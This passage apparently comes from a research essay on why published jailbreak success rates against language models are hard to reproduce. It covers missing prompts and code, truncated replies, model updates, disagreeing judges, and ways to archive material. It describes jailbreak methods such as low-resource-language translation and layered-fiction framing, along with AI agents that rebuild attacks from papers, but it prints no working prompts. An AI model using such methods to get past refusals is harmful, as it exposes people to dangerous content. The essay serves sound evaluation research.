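Those 900 came from Shen's team, and they show why researchers need full texts as well as other people's labels. Shen's team had relied largely on users' tags to identify jailbreaks, which is suitable for surveying what people share but not for training a detector. Piet's team started with 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks and had 2,674 after removing duplicates. They discarded 1,036 because these were stories written to get explicit content and couldn't be reused for other requests, then checked the rest by hand.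 Only about a third of the 2,674 were usable, and nobody could have corrected the labels without the texts.

The starting figure is puzzling because Shen's paper reports only 1,405 jailbreaks, including 405 from FlowGPT. Yet all 1,036 stories that Piet's team discarded came from that site. Shen's team may have added to the dataset after writing the paper, but Piet and colleagues don't explain the difference. A dated copy of each version would probably resolve it.

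### Missing prompts and code

A missing prompt is only one reason a second team might get a different success rate when it tests a published jailbreak. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that many studies can't be repeated because researchers withhold their prompts, keep their code private or test commercial models that keep changing. The paper doesn't estimate how many studies each problem affects.

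*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of missing material. The team had AI agents read papers about jailbreaks and write working versions of 30 attacks. The agents could also consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight. The team then ran each attack under conditions as close to the original test as possible. On average, the success rate was 0.26 percentage points above the published one, though individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

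Based on the success rates listed in the paper, attacks that the agents rebuilt with the original code averaged 2.0 points above their published rates, while those rebuilt from the attacks' own papers alone averaged 4.5 points below. But the rebuilt attacks typically differed from their published rates, in either direction, by about 6 points with code and 5 without. Code therefore seems to have made the rebuilt attacks stronger but not more faithful. The groups also contain different attacks, so something other than the code may explain the gap.

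Fang's team rebuilt five attacks with and without the code to isolate its effect. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Using the code raised the success rate by about 5 points for two of the attacks and by 48.6 points for the one that needed the most code. The five include the attacks that had most exceeded their published rates, so the average difference of 19.8 points is probably larger than the effect on a typical attack.

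Even this test didn't remove the prompts. Where a paper printed its templates, the agents copied them word for word, so the test mostly measures the effect of losing the software but keeping the wording. There is less to work from when a paper withholds its templates.

The overall results also look a little better than they should. The team had a second agent try to repair rebuilt attacks that fell more than 10 points short of their published rates, but made no such correction to attacks that exceeded them. For six difficult attacks, the repairs reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6.

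Fang and colleagues' agents needed 28 minutes per attack on average. If that speed is typical, deleting an attack's code won't delay researchers or attackers with such tools for long, provided the paper describes the method fully. The team acknowledges that its system could make misuse easier.

### Withheld replies

A shortened reply can make a failed attack look like a success. One research team claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the start of a reply that appeared to give instructions for making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and read the replies in full. Most were empty or incoherent, and the complete replies to the bomb request contained nothing anyone could act on.

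Souly's team knew the method and could translate the requests themselves, so a missing prompt can't explain why the two tests gave different results. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 between them. If the replies the first team received were equally useless, printing them in full would have exposed the problem without endangering anyone.

The team went on to test 37 published jailbreak methods on three models, using the same 313 forbidden requests. A language model scored each reply with the formula

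score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*) / 2,

where *r* is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 0 to 1 how specific and how convincing it is. A reply that doesn't refuse but is vague and unconvincing therefore scores close to zero, the same as a refusal.

On GPT-4o, only two of the 37 methods averaged above 0.5, and most averaged below 0.2. Souly and colleagues say these scores are usually far below those in the papers that introduced the methods. Part of the gap arises because an average quality score is not the same as a success rate. The low averages don't show that the three models were safe, because someone who picked the best method for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on each.

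The team also found that earlier studies had overstated their success partly because jailbreaks that were good at preventing refusals tended to make a model's answers worse. To separate the two effects, the team tried the jailbreaks on a model trained not to refuse. The quality of its answers fell most with the jailbreaks that other models refused least. GPT-4o also scored lower on ordinary exam questions when the team wrapped them in these jailbreaks. Researchers who count every reply without a refusal as a success can't detect this drop in quality, and others can't check for it later if the replies are missing.

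### Models that change

An update to a model can make an old result impossible to repeat. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks on successive versions of GPT-3.5. A researcher who had all 55 but could use only the November 2023 version would have got very different results from those on the earlier versions.

Publishing a prompt can also cause such a change. Chao and colleagues keep a public collection of jailbreaks, including some generated by software that searches for strings of characters that prevent refusals. In their main results, these succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% of the time on GPT-4. In an appendix, they report that the success rate on OpenAI's models dropped to about 5% after they released the prompts, and they suggest that OpenAI had patched its models against them. Since the rate on GPT-4 was already low, nearly all of the drop must have been on GPT-3.5. If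 they are right about the patch, publication helped OpenAI's users but also meant that nobody could repeat the 47% result, even with the exact prompts.

Open models avoid this problem because anyone who has kept a copy can run the same version years later. In tests by Chao's team, the most popular template from JailbreakChat failed on every request to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, but succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna, an older open model. Without the Vicuna result, a reader might have concluded that the template had never worked.

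A second team also has to know which model the first one used. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of mistakes in research on the security of language models, calls missing information of this kind "model ambiguity". A name such as "GPT-4" is too vague because it covers many versions. The review recommends reporting the exact version of a hosted model, or the exact upload of a downloaded model and how much it was compressed to save memory. Researchers should also say whether they used a chatbot's website or sent requests directly from a program, since the website may add hidden instructions or filters. There is no safety reason to leave these details out.

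### Judges that disagree

The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate, even when the prompts, models and replies are the same. Nguyen and colleagues say they used three judges on the same saved replies from their eight attacks. The average success rate was 68.3% when they searched for refusal phrases, 26.8% when they used a language model with Souly's scoring rules, and 20.0% when they used a classifier trained on people's preferences.

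The last two judges also gave different results for particular attacks. The language model rated an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction as successful 37.3% of the time, while the classifier never did.

Other teams have checked their judges against human labels. Chao's team had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreaks, and added 100 harmless examples. A search for refusal phrases matched the experts' verdicts 56.0% of the time, compared with just over 90% for both GPT-4 and the open model Llama 3. The team chose Llama 3 for its benchmark because OpenAI could change GPT-4. Souly's team had people score 1,361 replies from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484 on average, while the team's own method overstated it by 0.012.

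The number of tries may even reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues first tested one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 tries each, and the attack that uses layers of fiction succeeded on 32% with one try each. When the team allowed both up to five tries, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the fiction attack on 66%. The change also affected how the rewriting attack searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole difference. But a second team that didn't know the original settings could easily reach the opposite conclusion about which attack is more dangerous.

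### How much missing examples explain

The table below compares the sizes of these effects. It includes the experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning made it much less effective.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original code unavailable (Fang and colleagues, five attacks) | Paper, model and judge | 86.3% to 66.5% |
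| Exact wording lost (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell) | Meaning of the prompt | 61% to 10% |
| Model updated (Shen and colleagues, 55 jailbreaks) | Prompts | 67.1% to 10.3% |
| Judge replaced (Nguyen and colleagues, eight attacks) | Prompts, models and replies | 68.3% to 20.0% |

These figures come from different attacks and models, so they can't show what share of failed reproductions is due to missing examples. But if a paper prints its templates, losing the code probably lowers the success rate by roughly 6 to 20 points. The lower figure is the gap between the two groups of attacks in Fang's study, and the higher one comes from the five attacks that the team rebuilt both ways.

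The effect of losing the exact wording varies far more. It was severe in Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's experiment but seems to have been milder for Bisconti's poems. A researcher who has only a description can't know in advance how severe the effect will be.

Changes to models and judges can therefore account for differences at least as large as those from missing examples, and they affect even studies that published everything. Missing examples probably explain the smaller part of the disagreement between published success rates, but they make the other causes harder to identify. A team that has to use a substitute prompt can't hold the wording fixed the way Nguyen's team did when comparing judges.

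### Who can still do the work

None of these studies surveyed newcomers or independent researchers about how removals had affected them, but some report what resources the work requires. Chao and colleagues found that generating one of their computer-made jailbreaks took an average of 256,000 queries to an open model, while researchers can download the finished prompt from their store without running any. Without such a store, a laboratory with plenty of computing power could generate the prompts again, but a student with a laptop might be unable to.

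Testing existing prompts is cheap. Souly's team could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of its requests and score the replies in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. Human labels cost more. The team spent its whole $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 replies, about $1.84 each. Losing a set of labelled replies could therefore cost a small team more than losing the prompts.

Researchers may also need the forbidden requests more than the jailbreaks. Two months after releasing an early version of their benchmark, Chao and colleagues listed papers that had used it. Six used the requests, two used the stored jailbreaks, and one used the instructions for the judge. The list is short and early, but it suggests that a host could remove working templates and still leave up much of what other researchers use, including the requests, which don't help anyone get past a refusal.

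Saved replies may be especially important to researchers working in less-studied languages. Nguyen's team tested requests in Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and used software to translate the replies back into English. When a translated reply makes no sense, the model may have written nonsense or the software may have mistranslated a sensible reply. Someone who reads Zulu could check the original reply to find out which happened, but not if only the English translation survives.

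### Ways to keep a record

The simplest remedy is a public store like the one Chao and colleagues maintain. For each attack it keeps the prompts, the model's replies, the judge's verdicts and the settings, and its leaderboard records the date of each test. The team showed the material to leading AI companies before publishing it. They argue that the code for most of the attacks was already public, that search engines provide most of the information in the replies, and that developers can train models on the prompts. The search-engine argument was reasonable for 100 fairly ordinary requests in 2024, but it would not justify publishing a newer model's replies if they contain information that a search engine can't easily find.

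A public store also depends on its host. The jailbreaks in this store and the datasets from Shen's team and Piet's team are all on GitHub, so a change in GitHub's policy could affect all three. Researchers can reduce this risk by depositing a second copy in a research archive.

The team behind HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, deposited its prompts in February 2024 with Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. But the first version of Chao's paper said that HarmBench had released no jailbreaks, and Chao's team had to correct it later. The original paper needs to say where to find the deposit, because even specialists in the same field can overlook it.

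A sealed archive would suit material that is too dangerous to publish. A university library, for example, could keep the full prompts and replies and show them only to approved researchers. This would let two teams test the same wording without putting it on the open web. Someone would still have to decide whom to approve, and the archive could not lawfully hold some outputs, such as sexual images of children. A platform could also give a forum's posts to the archive before banning the forum, which would preserve the votes, dates and comments that collections of prompts usually leave out.

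Researchers who withhold a prompt can at least publish its hash, which lets them prove later which prompt they used. A hash is a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and it is not feasible to recover the text from the hash. If the reader who found the proofreader template publishes its hash now and the template in two years, anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same.

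If the template were short or predictable, someone might discover it by checking guesses against the hash. The reader can prevent this by adding a long random string to the template before hashing it, and publishing the string along with the template. But nobody can test a chatbot with a hash, and the hash is worthless if the reader loses the template.

Delayed release works better for open models than for hosted ones. Anyone can run an old open model when the prompts appear. With a hosted model, the delay is meant to give the developer time to fix the weakness, so the original result may be impossible to repeat once the prompts are public. The researchers would need to save the replies and the judge's verdicts at the time of the test and release them with the prompts. Readers could then check the original judgements, though they would have to trust that the replies were genuine.

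Researchers can sometimes avoid secrecy by choosing different requests. Souly and colleagues picked questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's replies would not create an information hazard. The library's readers could likewise test the chatbot only on novels whose endings are already in an encyclopedia. A study of whether a jailbroken model reveals dangerous information that isn't already public can't do this, because it needs requests whose answers nobody should publish. It has to rely on a sealed archive or on readers' trust.
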